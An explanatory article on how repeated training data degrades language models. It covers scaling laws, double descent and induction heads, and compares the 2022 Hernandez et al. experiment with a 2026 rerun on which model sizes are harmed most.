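# How repeated training data harms language models, and why mid-sized models can suffer most

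## Repetition, double descent and induction heads explained

Repeating a small part of an otherwise unique training set many times can worsen a language model's predictions on new text much more than the size of that part would suggest. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times could make a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million, although the other 90% of its training text was unique. Both a few repeats and very many did little harm, and the damage peaked in between, at a number of repeats that depended on the model's size. They suspect that memorizing the repeated text uses up much of the model's capacity, at the expense of general skills such as copying a pattern from earlier in the same document.

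### Loss and model size

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the models in the 2022 experiments had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that come next in the training text get higher probabilities.

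Loss measures how far a model's predictions miss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Researchers average this over many tokens and report it in nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm. Hernandez and colleagues take 2.0 nats as a typical loss for a model with 800 million parameters and 2.2 for one with 400 million. At those losses, the larger model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%, and the smaller one about 11%.

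Training loss is a model's loss on the text it learns from, and test loss is its loss on text the researchers held back. A model can lower its training loss by learning something about language, which also lowers test loss, or by memorizing particular sentences, which doesn't.

Test loss falls with model size in a very regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when data is plentiful, loss follows a power law:

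L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters (excluding those that only encode vocabulary and positions) and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. The law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so a training run that has gone wrong shows up as a point above the line.

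Because the line is shallow, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in size. On Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a model whose loss is a little over 5% too high performs like a model half as large. (The round figures of 2.0 and 2.2 nats imply a steeper law, with about 10% per halving, so the relationship between loss and size varies from one set-up to another.) Effective model size builds on this relationship and means the size of the clean model that would reach the same score. A "2x reduction" in effective model size means the model does as well as a clean one with half its parameters.

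A later form of the law, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), includes a minimum loss. It fits loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and E is the entropy of natural text, the part that no model could predict, however large. Scaling therefore can't bring the loss on new text to zero, but a model that has memorized a passage can predict every word of it, so this minimum doesn't apply to memorized text.

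### Where repeats come from

Most repetition in training corpora is accidental. Web pages contain text copied from other pages, and removing all the copies from billions of documents is hard. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) examined corpora whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates. C4's builders had hashed every paragraph of this cleaned web crawl of 360 million documents and dropped the matches. Lee and colleagues still found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurred 61,036 times. They classed 3.04% of the examples in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, as near-duplicates.

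Simple matching misses near-duplicates because the copies differ slightly. One pair in C4 was the same flight advertisement with different cities and months. Most near-duplicate clusters in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced how much text a model could recite when that text had appeared up to about 100 times in the original corpus, but did not help with text repeated more often. The paper suggests that no deduplication method catches every duplicate at this scale, partly because there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate.

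Other repeats are deliberate. Developers often have a limited stock of text they think is good, such as an encyclopedia, and they upweight it, meaning the model sees it more often than its natural share. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, treats the number of copies found on the web as a rough sign of quality. Its recipe gives documents with 2 to 5 duplicates a weight of 3, and the weight climbs in steps to 10 for those with more than 1,000. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training corpus, also removes duplicates and then puts some back, a step it calls rehydration. But it disputes those weights, because the most heavily duplicated documents were generally of lower quality.

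This harm comes from repeating a small pool of documents many times within an otherwise fresh corpus. Repeating a whole corpus is different. A developer who runs out of text can train on everything two or three times, so that every document has the same repeat count. Muennighoff and colleagues studied that case in 2023 and found that up to roughly four passes did almost no harm, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026).

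Three quantities describe how a training run repeats data. T is the total number of training tokens. The repeated fraction, f, is the share of those tokens that comes from a pool of repeated documents, counting every copy. The repeat count, R, is the number of times the model sees each document in the pool. The pool therefore holds about fT/R unique tokens. If T is 100 billion and f is 0.1, repeats take up 10 billion tokens, which could come from a pool of 1 billion tokens seen 10 times, 100 million seen 100 times, or 10 million seen 1,000 times. To measure the harm, researchers compare the model with a clean baseline, a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens without deliberate repetition.

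Memorization here means lowering the loss on particular training texts by storing them, without improving on new text. Generalization is improvement that carries over to data the model has never seen. The clearest sign of memorization is a loss near zero on the repeated pool while test loss stays flat or rises. This comparison only works if the test set contains no copies of training text, but test sets often contain some. The wedding sentence also appeared 61 times in C4's validation set, so a model that had merely memorized it would have scored better there without generalizing.

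### Double descent

As repeats increase, the damage rises and then falls, which resembles a pattern already known from smaller models. In the textbook account, a model with too few parameters misses the structure in its data, one with too many also fits the noise, and a size in between works best. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that as the model kept growing, test error fell, rose to a peak, and then fell again, typically ending below the earlier low point. They called this double descent. The peak sits at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly.

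Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, give the simple example of trying to recover a cubic curve by fitting polynomials to noisy points from it. A straight line gets many points wrong and a cubic does very well. Beyond that, the fit worsens as the degree rises, and it is terrible when the degree is just large enough for the polynomial to pass through every noisy point. At degree 1,000 the polynomial still passes through every point, but it follows the true curve closely.

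The usual explanation is that at the threshold, effectively only one curve fits all the points, so it has to bend to match all the noise, which ruins its overall shape. Well past the threshold, many curves fit the points, some of them smooth, and training tends to find a smooth one.

The argument depends heavily on that last step. A commenter on the post pointed out that the good result at degree 1,000 depends on how the polynomials are scaled, and that under another natural scaling the large polynomial also overfits badly. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed, but added that the two failures look different. The very large polynomial is fairly smooth with narrow spikes, while one of degree 20 is wrong more or less everywhere and has much higher test error. Extra size therefore makes a good fit possible, but something in the training has to favour it.

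Double descent also happens over training time. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the post, defines a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises that number, as does a bigger network, so a single model can cross the threshold partway through a run. In the paper's experiments with image classifiers, the test error of a large network fell, rose, then fell again. For a medium-sized network, which could only just fit its data by the end of training, test error fell, then rose, and did not fall again. Networks too small to fit the data kept improving.

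The peak moves toward larger models as the amount of data grows, because fitting more examples takes a bigger model. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models on 4,000 sentences and on 18,000, and for some model sizes the larger set gave worse results.

Large language models typically train on far more text than they could fit exactly, and Hernandez and colleagues remark that such models generally lie outside the range where earlier work had found double descent. But a model can fit a small pool of repeated text almost perfectly, even when the rest of the corpus is far too large to fit. The pool alone can then have its own double descent threshold. Consistent with this, Hernandez and colleagues found the worst damage where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

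The resemblance is suggestive but doesn't establish the mechanism. Mathematicians can derive the double descent curve for linear regression and a few related models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the situation in deep networks as more complex. The peak is also strongest when some training examples are mislabeled, and it can shrink to a plateau when none are. Ordinary text has no labels to get wrong, but a peak also appeared in the translation models without added label noise.

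### Attention and the induction head

A model may also lose other abilities when it memorizes. The language models in these experiments are transformers, which use attention heads to move information between positions in a text. For each position, a head computes weights over the tokens so far and uses them to mix information from those tokens into the current position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. Each layer has several heads, and later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added.

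An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, if each word is one token, the head makes "sat" more likely after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe the underlying circuit, which needs two heads in different layers.

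In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head at the newest token, the second "cat", attends to that position. It copies the token there, which raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Once "sat" has appeared, the same steps predict "on", then the rest of the sentence. A model with only one layer can't do this, because the induction head uses information that an earlier layer has already copied.

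The circuit works for any tokens A and B because it doesn't rely on stored information about which words tend to follow which. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads with random tokens. They show the model a meaningless sequence, repeat it, and check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and whether it makes that token more likely. A head's prefix-matching score measures how strongly it attends to that token. Memorized text doesn't help, because the model has never seen the sequence before. Hernandez and colleagues therefore count copying from context as a form of generalization, which is why they took an interest when repeated data damaged it more than it damaged overall test loss.

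Induction heads may matter well beyond literal copying. Tokens late in a passage are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more context. Olsson and colleagues call this fall in loss in-context learning, and measure it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. (Others use the term more narrowly, for picking up a task from a few examples in a prompt.) Most of the ability appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, in the same period that induction heads formed. The researchers also found heads that continue a pattern when the earlier words are only similar, as when a model translates a sentence word by word.

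"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents much better evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in small models than in large ones. In small models with only attention layers, the researchers could analyze the circuit and switch off individual heads, and the paper describes the evidence there as strong and causal. For large models, the evidence is mostly a correlation between induction heads and in-context learning over the course of training. A large model that loses both its induction heads and its ability to learn from context fits the theory, but something else could have damaged both.

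## The 2022 experiment with a small repeated subset

Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic designed their experiment so that a model trained with repeated data would differ from its baseline only in the repetition. They drew the repeated documents at random from the same corpus as the rest of the training text, so these documents were no better or worse than the others on average. A higher test loss therefore had to come from training on them repeatedly instead of on fresh text. The test set came from the same corpus but contained none of the repeated documents.

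### The design in tokens

The team trained transformers with up to about a billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. They varied the model size, the repeated fraction f and the pool size. Together, f and the pool size determine the repeat count R.

In the main case, f is 10%. At the setting in the paper's abstract, the model trains 100 times on a pool of 100 million tokens. The abstract's 0.1% counts each document in the pool once, while the 10% left over from its "other 90%" counts every copy. If the copies were spread evenly over training, each document would reappear about once every billion tokens.

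Changing R while holding f fixed doesn't change the amount of training on repeated text, the amount of fresh text or the compute used. If two runs that differ only in R end with different test losses, the difference must come from how concentrated the repeats are.

The models also had the same proportions. Hernandez and colleagues took their training settings from an earlier paper by the same company, in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In those settings, the width of the network (the number of values it carries at each position) is always 128 times its number of layers, so the parameter count grows with the cube of the depth:

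N ≈ 197,000 × (number of layers)³

The 16-layer model has about 810 million parameters and is the "800M" model in the main result. The 12-layer model has about 340 million parameters, and the 2-layer model has about 1.6 million. Each model has a context window of 8,192 tokens, so a pool of 100 million tokens would fill only about 12,000 windows.

Askell and colleagues had removed near-duplicates from their data and trained on it only once, so a baseline trained that way should have little repetition in its data. It probably has some, since Lee and colleagues found many copies in corpora that others had already deduplicated. If so, the comparison would slightly understate the harm from repetition, because the baseline would be slightly harmed too.

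### From test loss to effective model size

To find a damaged model's effective size, Hernandez and colleagues first train clean models of several sizes and fit a power law to their test losses. They then read off the fitted line how large a clean model with the damaged model's loss would be. Dividing this effective size by the real size gives a multiplier. If the law has the form L = (N_c/N)^α, the multiplier is

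effective size / real size = (clean loss / observed loss)^(1/α)

With Kaplan and colleagues' α of 0.076, 1/α is about 13, so a loss 1% too high reduces a model's effective size by about 12%.

In the main case, the abstract gives the damaged 800M model an effective size of 400M parameters, while the body of the paper describes its loss as nearly as high as a 340M model's. These figures are compatible, because a loss slightly below the 340M model's implies an effective size somewhat above 340M. The 340M model was the next smaller one the team had trained, and 400M is half of 800M.

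The damage depends heavily on how much of the training run consists of repeated data. The table shows the largest reduction at each repeated fraction, and its last column converts that reduction back into loss using the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues.

| Repeated fraction f | Tokens from the pool, counting copies | Fresh tokens | Largest reduction in effective size | Approximate rise in test loss |
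|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 billion | 97 billion | 1.15x | 1% |
| 10% | 10 billion | 90 billion | about 2x | 5% |
| 50% | 50 billion | 50 billion | 10x (800M model) | 19% |
| 90% | 90 billion | 10 billion | 73x | 39% |

The rises in loss would be larger if the team's own baselines follow a steeper law, as the round figures of 2.0 and 2.2 nats suggest. On those figures, a 10x reduction would make the loss about 37% too high. Hernandez and colleagues also tried repeating 1%, but the results were too noisy to use in their fits.

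At 3% repeated data, even the worst repeat count does modest harm, which a developer might not notice. Going from 3% to 10% roughly triples the repeated tokens and multiplies the excess loss by about five. The very large reductions at the bottom of the table occur only when half or more of the training run comes from a small pool, and developers would not normally build a corpus that way.

The largest multipliers also need some caution. At f = 50%, a model with 1.5 million parameters performed like a clean one with 30,000, a 50x reduction. But by the formula above, even a single layer of this transformer family has nearly 200,000 parameters, so the 30,000 figure is an extrapolation that can't be checked by training a model of that size. The 10x reduction for the 800M model is easier to interpret because its effective size, about 80 million parameters, is well above the size of the smallest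 models in the experiment.

At high repeated fractions, the comparison with the baseline also mixes the effect of the repeats with the effect of having less fresh text. At f = 90%, the model gets only 10 billion fresh tokens, a tenth of what the baseline gets, so it would do worse even if the repeats had no effect.

At f = 10%, the shortage of fresh text is too small to account for much of the damage. Chudnovsky and colleagues reran the 10% design in 2026 and measured the damage in training compute. At its worst repeat count, their 344M model matched the loss of a clean run that used about 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had merely been wasted, the model would still have learned from the other 90% and matched a clean run with roughly 90% of the compute. Most of the lost compute is therefore due to harm from the repeated tokens, beyond the fresh text they displaced.

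Chudnovsky and colleagues chose this measure because they consider effective model size outdated and hard to compare across model sizes and lengths of training. Developers plan training around compute, which is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. In the 2022 experiment, every model gets the same 100 billion tokens, so a clean model half as large takes half as much compute to train. But a developer with half the compute would normally cut both the model size and the number of tokens, and would get a better model than one half as large trained on all 100 billion tokens. A 2x reduction in effective model size therefore normally wastes more than half the compute.

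An alternative measure is compute-equivalent loss, the share of a run's compute that is wasted compared with the best-fitting line through clean runs. For the 344M model it was 33%. Compute grows with the square of model size along that line, so the remaining 67% is enough to train a model about 18% smaller on about 18% fewer tokens. That sounds much milder than a 2x reduction. Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement, and part may come from the smaller model and the different corpus.

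The compute measure relies on a line with three free parameters, which Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted to six clean runs, so they treat the percentages as estimates and trust the shape of the curve more. Both units make a small difference in loss look large. Across their runs, the highest test loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% above the baseline, with a median of 3.1%.

### What happens during training

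At f = 90%, some models got worse partway through training. A shortage of fresh text would not explain this, because it would only slow learning. Hernandez and colleagues plotted the test loss of 800M-parameter models over the course of training, with a separate curve for each repeat count. Several of the curves at f = 90% fell, rose in the middle of training, then fell again. This is double descent over training time, which Nakkiran and colleagues had already found in image classifiers.

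At f = 50%, the bumps turned into long plateaus. Test loss fell, stayed almost level for much of training, and then fell again. A plausible explanation is that fresh text keeps lowering test loss while memorizing the pool raises it. When nine tokens in ten come from the pool, the effect of memorization can be larger for a while, so test loss rises. With an even split, the two effects roughly cancel. A plateau is harder to spot than a bump because learning curves flatten anyway, so a developer without a clean baseline might mistake it for the normal end of progress.

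Hernandez and colleagues attribute the damage at the end of training to these learning curves, which helps explain why the harm peaks at a middling repeat count. Every run stops at 100 billion tokens, so the damage depends on where the model is on its curve by then. With a large pool and few repeats, the model has memorized little of the pool, so the rise hasn't started. With a tiny pool and very many repeats, it memorizes the pool early, with little harm, and has most of the run left to recover. With a medium-sized pool and a middling number of repeats, training ends while the model is still in the bad stretch or has only just left it.

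On this account, longer training could repair some of the damage, as it did for the large image classifiers. But a longer run changes the experiment, because either the model sees the pool more often or the pool has to grow to keep R fixed. Adding fresh text at the end would also lower f.

### A warning sign in the training loss

The harm peaks as the loss on the repeated pool nears zero. Hernandez and colleagues illustrated this with models of different sizes that had all seen their pool about 120 times. The smaller models' test loss stayed close to the straight line followed by models trained without repeated data. The larger models' test loss departed from that line, starting at the sizes where the loss on the pool began to fall steeply.

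Developers can check for this damage by recording the loss on repeated documents separately from the loss on everything else and comparing the two during training. If a model predicts repeated documents only slightly better than fresh ones, it has memorized little of them. If the loss on repeated documents is dropping toward zero, the model is memorizing them, and the damage to test loss is likely near its peak. The average loss over all training data can hide this drop, especially when repeated documents supply only a tenth of the tokens.

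The idea follows from earlier work on double descent, in which performance can suffer around the threshold where training error gets close to zero. Nakkiran and colleagues were unsure exactly where this range begins and ends. They had no principled definition of "close to zero" and used a training error of 10% as a rule of thumb. They also did not fully understand what determines the width of the range.

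This vagueness also affects developers who use the diagnostic. A very small pool that the model has seen thousands of times also has near-zero loss, yet it does little harm to the final model, so near-zero loss shows that the model has memorized the pool but not whether the harm is at its peak or past it. When the loss falls is more informative, since an early fall leaves time for recovery. The developer also needs to know which documents repeat, which is easy for text upweighted on purpose but much harder for near-duplicates that deduplication missed.

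### Python

Hernandez and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on Python code, with half of the tokens coming from a repeated pool. Test loss was worst over a middle range of repeat counts, and that range depended on the size of the model, so the effect isn't limited to English prose.

The baseline for the Python runs may also have included repeated data. Askell and colleagues report training for 100 billion tokens on a Python corpus of about 45 billion unique tokens, a little more than two passes. If the 2022 models used that corpus for the same length of training, even those without a deliberately repeated subset saw most files about twice. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, two passes over a whole corpus do little harm, so this probably doesn't affect the result much.

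In a separate test, the team measured the loss on Python code for models trained on text with repeats. A model that had only overfit to the wording of its training text might do worse on similar English text, but there is no obvious reason it would do worse on code. If the repeats had caused more general damage, its loss on Python should also be higher.

Repeated data also slightly worsened the models' performance on Python. The losses corresponded to an average size multiplier of 0.84 at a repeated fraction of 50% and 0.75 at 90%. The researchers averaged over model sizes because the measurements were noisy and showed no clear trend with size. They call the drop disproportionate, which implies that the multipliers describe damage beyond what the models' test loss on text would predict. If 0.84 were the total damage, it would be far milder than the 10x reduction in effective size that an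 800M-parameter model can suffer on text at the same repeated fraction.

On that reading, the two effects multiply, so an 800M model that performs like an 80M model on text would perform like a model of about 67M parameters on Python. The extra harm is much smaller than the harm to copying from context, but it is hard to attribute to a quirk of the English test set.

### Limits of the experiment

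The first limitation Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge is that they trained every model on the same budget of 100 billion tokens. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and the worst repeat count might change if the budget grew with the model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* popularized a standard of about 20 tokens per parameter, which every model in the experiment exceeded. The 800M model got about 125 tokens per parameter, and a 1.5M model got more than 60,000.

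Chudnovsky and colleagues describe this differently, writing in their introduction that the fixed budget left the larger models undertrained. They give the budget as 300 billion tokens there, but as 100 billion later in the paper. With either figure, the 800M model was trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter, and the smaller models on far more. The mismatch they point to is real, but all the models were above that ratio, including the larger ones.

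Their rerun still settles the main worry. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, and for most sizes they also tried budgets from a quarter of that to four times as much. The damage again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, which changed little with the length of training. They ran each setting only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary with the random seed. The peaks were often broad, and in some sets of runs the damage fell only slightly at very high repeat counts.

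A second limit is that the repeated text was chosen at random. This isolates the effect of repetition, but when developers repeat text on purpose, they usually choose text they consider valuable, and its value could outweigh the harm. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tests a case closer to this, in which a model trains several times on a chosen target corpus alongside generic data, and the researchers measure its loss on held-out text from the target. For a model with 520 million parameters, 8 repeats gave a lower loss than either 4 or 16. The loss was lower with 8 repeats than with 16 in all twelve pairs of runs, by an average of 0.524 nats in one set of six pairs and 0.509 in the other.

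Repeating wanted text can therefore help up to a point and hurt beyond it. This result is only loosely comparable with the 2022 experiment. In the later study, halving the repeat count also halved the training run, from 2 billion tokens to 1 billion, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The test text also came from the target corpus, so the result doesn't show how the repeats affected the model's predictions on other kinds of text, where the 2022 team found the harm.

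Hernandez and colleagues also measured loss rather than performance on tasks such as answering questions or solving problems. An 800M model with the test loss of a 400M model may not have the same abilities as the 400M model, because two models can reach the same average loss while making different errors. The Python result suggests this happened here, since the damaged models did worse on code than their loss on text implied. Effective model size may therefore overstate a damaged model's ability on some tasks and understate it on others. Chudnovsky and colleagues also relied on held-out loss, so their rerun doesn't resolve this question.

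Finally, the team did not test whether regularization would reduce the damage. Regularization is any training method that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. A common form is weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters toward zero, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps pushing it away from zero. This might make the repeated data harder to memorize.

There is now some evidence that strong weight decay reduces the harm from repeated data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measures how much higher a model's loss is after several passes over its data than after the same number of fresh tokens. Strong weight decay cut this penalty by about 70%. However, those runs repeated the whole training set, whereas Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small pool inside a mostly fresh corpus. A method that limits memorization in the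 first case may be less effective in the second, where most of the text is fresh and does not lead to overfitting. The 2026 rerun of the small-pool design used a fixed weight decay of only 0.01.

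## Which model sizes are harmed most

Which models count as "mid-sized" depends on how many times the data is repeated. A repeat count that badly damages one model can leave a much larger or smaller one almost unharmed.

In Hernandez and colleagues' runs with 10% repeated data, the model size harmed most depended on the number of repeats. At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size trained on clean data, without the repeats. A model with a billion parameters did better, performing like a clean model 0.8 times its size. At 122 repeats, models with up to about 100 million parameters did almost as well as clean ones, and the harm was centred near a billion parameters.

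This makes small trial runs a poor guide to larger ones. Suppose a developer tests a data mix on a 50M model before training a 1B model on it. With 1,220 repeats, the trial would look worse than the real run, but with 122 repeats, the trial would look fine and the 1B model would be harmed.

The largest models in the experiment had about a billion parameters, so the results at 122 repeats show the damage starting but not fading. Even larger models may well recover, as the larger models did at 1,220 repeats, but the experiment did not test this.

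### The band of harmful repeat counts

Hernandez and colleagues summarized the pattern as a band on a plot of model size against repeat count. For each model size, they looked for the repeat counts on either side of the peak at which the harm was half its maximum on a log scale. If the worst repeat count makes a model perform like one 0.5 times its size, the halfway point is about 0.71 times its size. They then fitted a power law to each edge of the band:

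E = k × N^α

Here E is the repeat count, N is the number of parameters, and k and α are fitted constants. The paper gives k as 4.2 million for the lower edge and 51 million for the upper edge, and prints α as 56 and 50. Those exponents can't be right, because an exponent of 50 would make the upper edge for an 800M model a number with more than 400 digits.

The printed values have probably lost a minus sign and a decimal point, which would make the edges

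lower edge: R ≈ 4.2 × 10⁶ × N^−0.56

upper edge: R ≈ 5.1 × 10⁷ × N^−0.50

This correction is an inference, but it agrees with two of the paper's statements. Hernandez and colleagues write that their fit predicts meaningful harm from only 2 repeats in a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. The corrected lower edge gives 2.1 repeats at that size. They also report that at 122 repeats, harm began at around 100 million parameters, and the corrected lower edge reaches 122 repeats at 126 million. With positive exponents, the repeat counts that cause harm would rise with model size, the opposite of what they found.

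| Parameters | Lower edge (repeats) | Upper edge (repeats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 500 | 16,000 |
| 100 million | 140 | 5,100 |
| 800 million | 43 | 1,800 |
| 175 billion (extrapolated) | 2 | 120 |

For an 800M model, the harmful band runs from roughly 43 to 1,800 repeats, which includes the 100 repeats in the paper's headline result. At every size in the table, the upper edge of the band is at least 30 times the lower one, so a developer could damage a model without hitting an exact number of repeats.

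The same formulas give the range of model sizes harmed at a fixed repeat count. At 1,220 repeats, the range is about 2 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and its midpoint on a log scale is about 60 million, which fits the observed dip. At 122 repeats, the range is 126 million to about 175 billion, with a midpoint near 5 billion. That midpoint is well beyond the largest model in the experiment, so the bottom of this dip may be above the one billion parameters where the team placed it.

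According to one caption in the paper, harm set in at about 400 million parameters at 12,200 repeats. But in the band, the models harmed at that count have fewer than 20 million parameters. The band's lower edge reaches 400 million parameters at about 64 repeats, so the 12,200 is probably another misprint.

The band's edges are also approximate. Each curve used to estimate them had just six measured points, so the true peak could easily fall between two of them. The individual fits were noisy, and a clean trend appeared only after the team averaged over repeated fractions from 3% to 90%. For example, the formula puts the 1B model at 1,220 repeats inside the band, which extends to about 1,600 repeats at that size, but the model's measured multiplier of 0.8 means it had already recovered past the halfway point. Hernandez and colleagues say they would not claim "extremely accurate estimates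 for the exact boundaries" and that a different set-up, especially different regularization, could move them.

A model inside the band may still suffer only minor harm. The band's edges are where the harm is half its maximum for a given repeated fraction, and at a repeated fraction of 3%, that maximum is only a 1.15x reduction in effective model size.

The GPT-3 prediction calls for the most caution, because it extends the fit to a model about 175 times larger than any in the experiment. It is also for a model trained on only 100 billion tokens. Hernandez and colleagues expected less damage in practice, since developers train large models for longer and training past the double descent peak helps. From their Python runs, they similarly predicted that a model of about 200 billion parameters would still be in the harmful region on a second pass. But the Python fit was noisier, and its two edges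 were not parallel.

### A rerun with larger budgets for larger models

Because every model in the 2022 experiment had the same token budget, a trend with model size could partly be a trend with tokens per parameter. Chudnovsky and colleagues separated the two by giving each model a budget in proportion to its size:

T = 20 × OT × N

T is the number of training tokens, and OT is a multiplier with a value of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. At OT = 1, the smallest model trains on about 0.7 billion tokens and the largest on about 6.9 billion. At the same multiplier, a model ten times larger trains on ten times as many tokens, so it uses a hundred times as much compute (roughly 6NT, where N is the number of parameters).

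The researchers trained models of six sizes, with 34, 48, 63, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of openly released language models. The text came from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated corpus of educational web pages. As in the main 2022 case, 10% of the training tokens came from a repeated pool. The researchers shuffled the copies randomly into the fresh text and varied the repeat count from 1 to as high as 20,000. They tested every model on the same 150 million held-out tokens.

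For each size and budget, they fitted a bell-shaped curve to the test loss against the logarithm of the repeat count, and took its top as the worst repeat count. A power law described how the worst count changed with size:

worst R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96

The 34M model did worst when its training data included a pool of about 50,000 tokens repeated roughly 1,400 times. The 344M model did worst with a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. So for a model ten times larger, the most harmful pool was about 90 times larger and was repeated about a ninth as many times.

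The most harmful repeat count hardly changed with the token budget. Because a longer run with the same repeat count draws on a larger pool of repeated data, the most harmful pool size for a given model size grows with the token budget. Hernandez and colleagues had expected the harmful region to shift for models trained with the best balance of size and data. These runs show no strong shift in the range they cover, but they don't rule one out for larger models.

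According to the paper's abstract, the most damaging amount of repeated data "grows more quickly than compute". This conflicts with the paper's fit, in which that amount grows as compute to the power 0.93, slightly more slowly than compute. Between the smallest and largest models, the amount grew about 90-fold and compute about 100-fold. The amount did grow much faster than the token budget, which rose tenfold. Chudnovsky and colleagues left the claim about compute out of the abstract on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the paper.

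The power law must eventually break down, because the worst pool it predicts keeps growing with model size but can't exceed the 10% of training tokens set aside for it. At that limit, which the formula reaches at about 60 billion parameters, each document appears only once, so there is no repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues recognize this and don't treat the law as an exact prediction for very large models.

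### Do the two experiments agree?

The peaks measured in 2026 fall inside the 2022 band. At 34 million parameters, the peak was at 1,400 repeats, and the band runs from about 250 to 8,700. At 344 million, the peak was at 155 repeats, and the band runs from about 70 to 2,750. The agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different architectures, corpora and token budgets, but the band is too wide for this to be a demanding test.

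In the 2026 results, the most harmful repeat count falls almost in inverse proportion to model size, with an exponent of −0.96, while the edges of the 2022 band fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of model size. If the 2026 trend continued to larger models, it would leave the 2022 band at about 2 billion parameters.

Much of this difference may come from how the two teams counted parameters. A language model has embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the vectors that the network processes, and often a second set that converts the network's output back into token probabilities. The 2022 sizes exclude both sets, while the 2026 sizes include them. Because Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, these two sets make up 85% of the parameters in the 34M model and 51% in the 344M model.

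Excluding embeddings, the smallest model has 4.9 million parameters and the largest has 169 million, a 34-fold range instead of a tenfold one. The worst repeat count still falls by a factor of nine across that range, so its scaling exponent is about −0.62, much closer to the −0.50 and −0.56 of the 2022 band. Both peaks remain inside the band when embeddings are excluded, though near its lower edge.

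This recalculation is rough because it uses only the two end points. It raises the size at which the worst count would fall to one from about 60 billion parameters to several hundred billion. Because the prediction depends so much on the method of counting, it shouldn't guide anyone's choice of data.

Another reason for caution at large sizes is that a large model may in effect be trained on more repetition than a count of exact copies suggests. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. Two documents with the same meaning but different wording can push a sufficiently capable model's parameters in the same direction, much as two exact copies would.

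### Do larger models lose more?

It's easy to confuse three claims about size:

- At a fixed repeat count, the harm is greatest at some middle size. The 2022 results at 1,220 repeats support this.
- When each model gets its own worst repeat count, larger models lose more. This is what the 2026 results show, if the loss is measured in compute.
- A larger model trained with repeats ends up with a higher test loss than a smaller one trained the same way. Neither of the other claims implies this.

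The first two are compatible. The 34M model is harmed most at 1,400 repeats, which is well past the most harmful count for the 344M model, so the larger model can do relatively better there even if it is harmed more at its own worst count. But if the harm at the worst count does increase with model size, the model harmed most at a given repeat count will be somewhat larger than the model for which that count is the worst.

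To calculate compute-equivalent loss, the share of a run's compute that is wasted, Chudnovsky and colleagues used the curve they had fitted to their six clean runs, one for each model size at 20 tokens per parameter:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^−0.317

C is the training compute in floating-point operations, and 2.365 nats is the estimated floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Solving for C gives the compute C* that a clean run would need to reach a loss L. The compute-equivalent loss is then

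1 − C*/C

where C is the compute that the damaged run actually used. For the 344M model, C is about 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the curve gives a clean loss of 2.93 nats. At the worst repeat count its loss was about 3.01, which a clean run would reach with 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 67% as many. The compute-equivalent loss is therefore 0.33.

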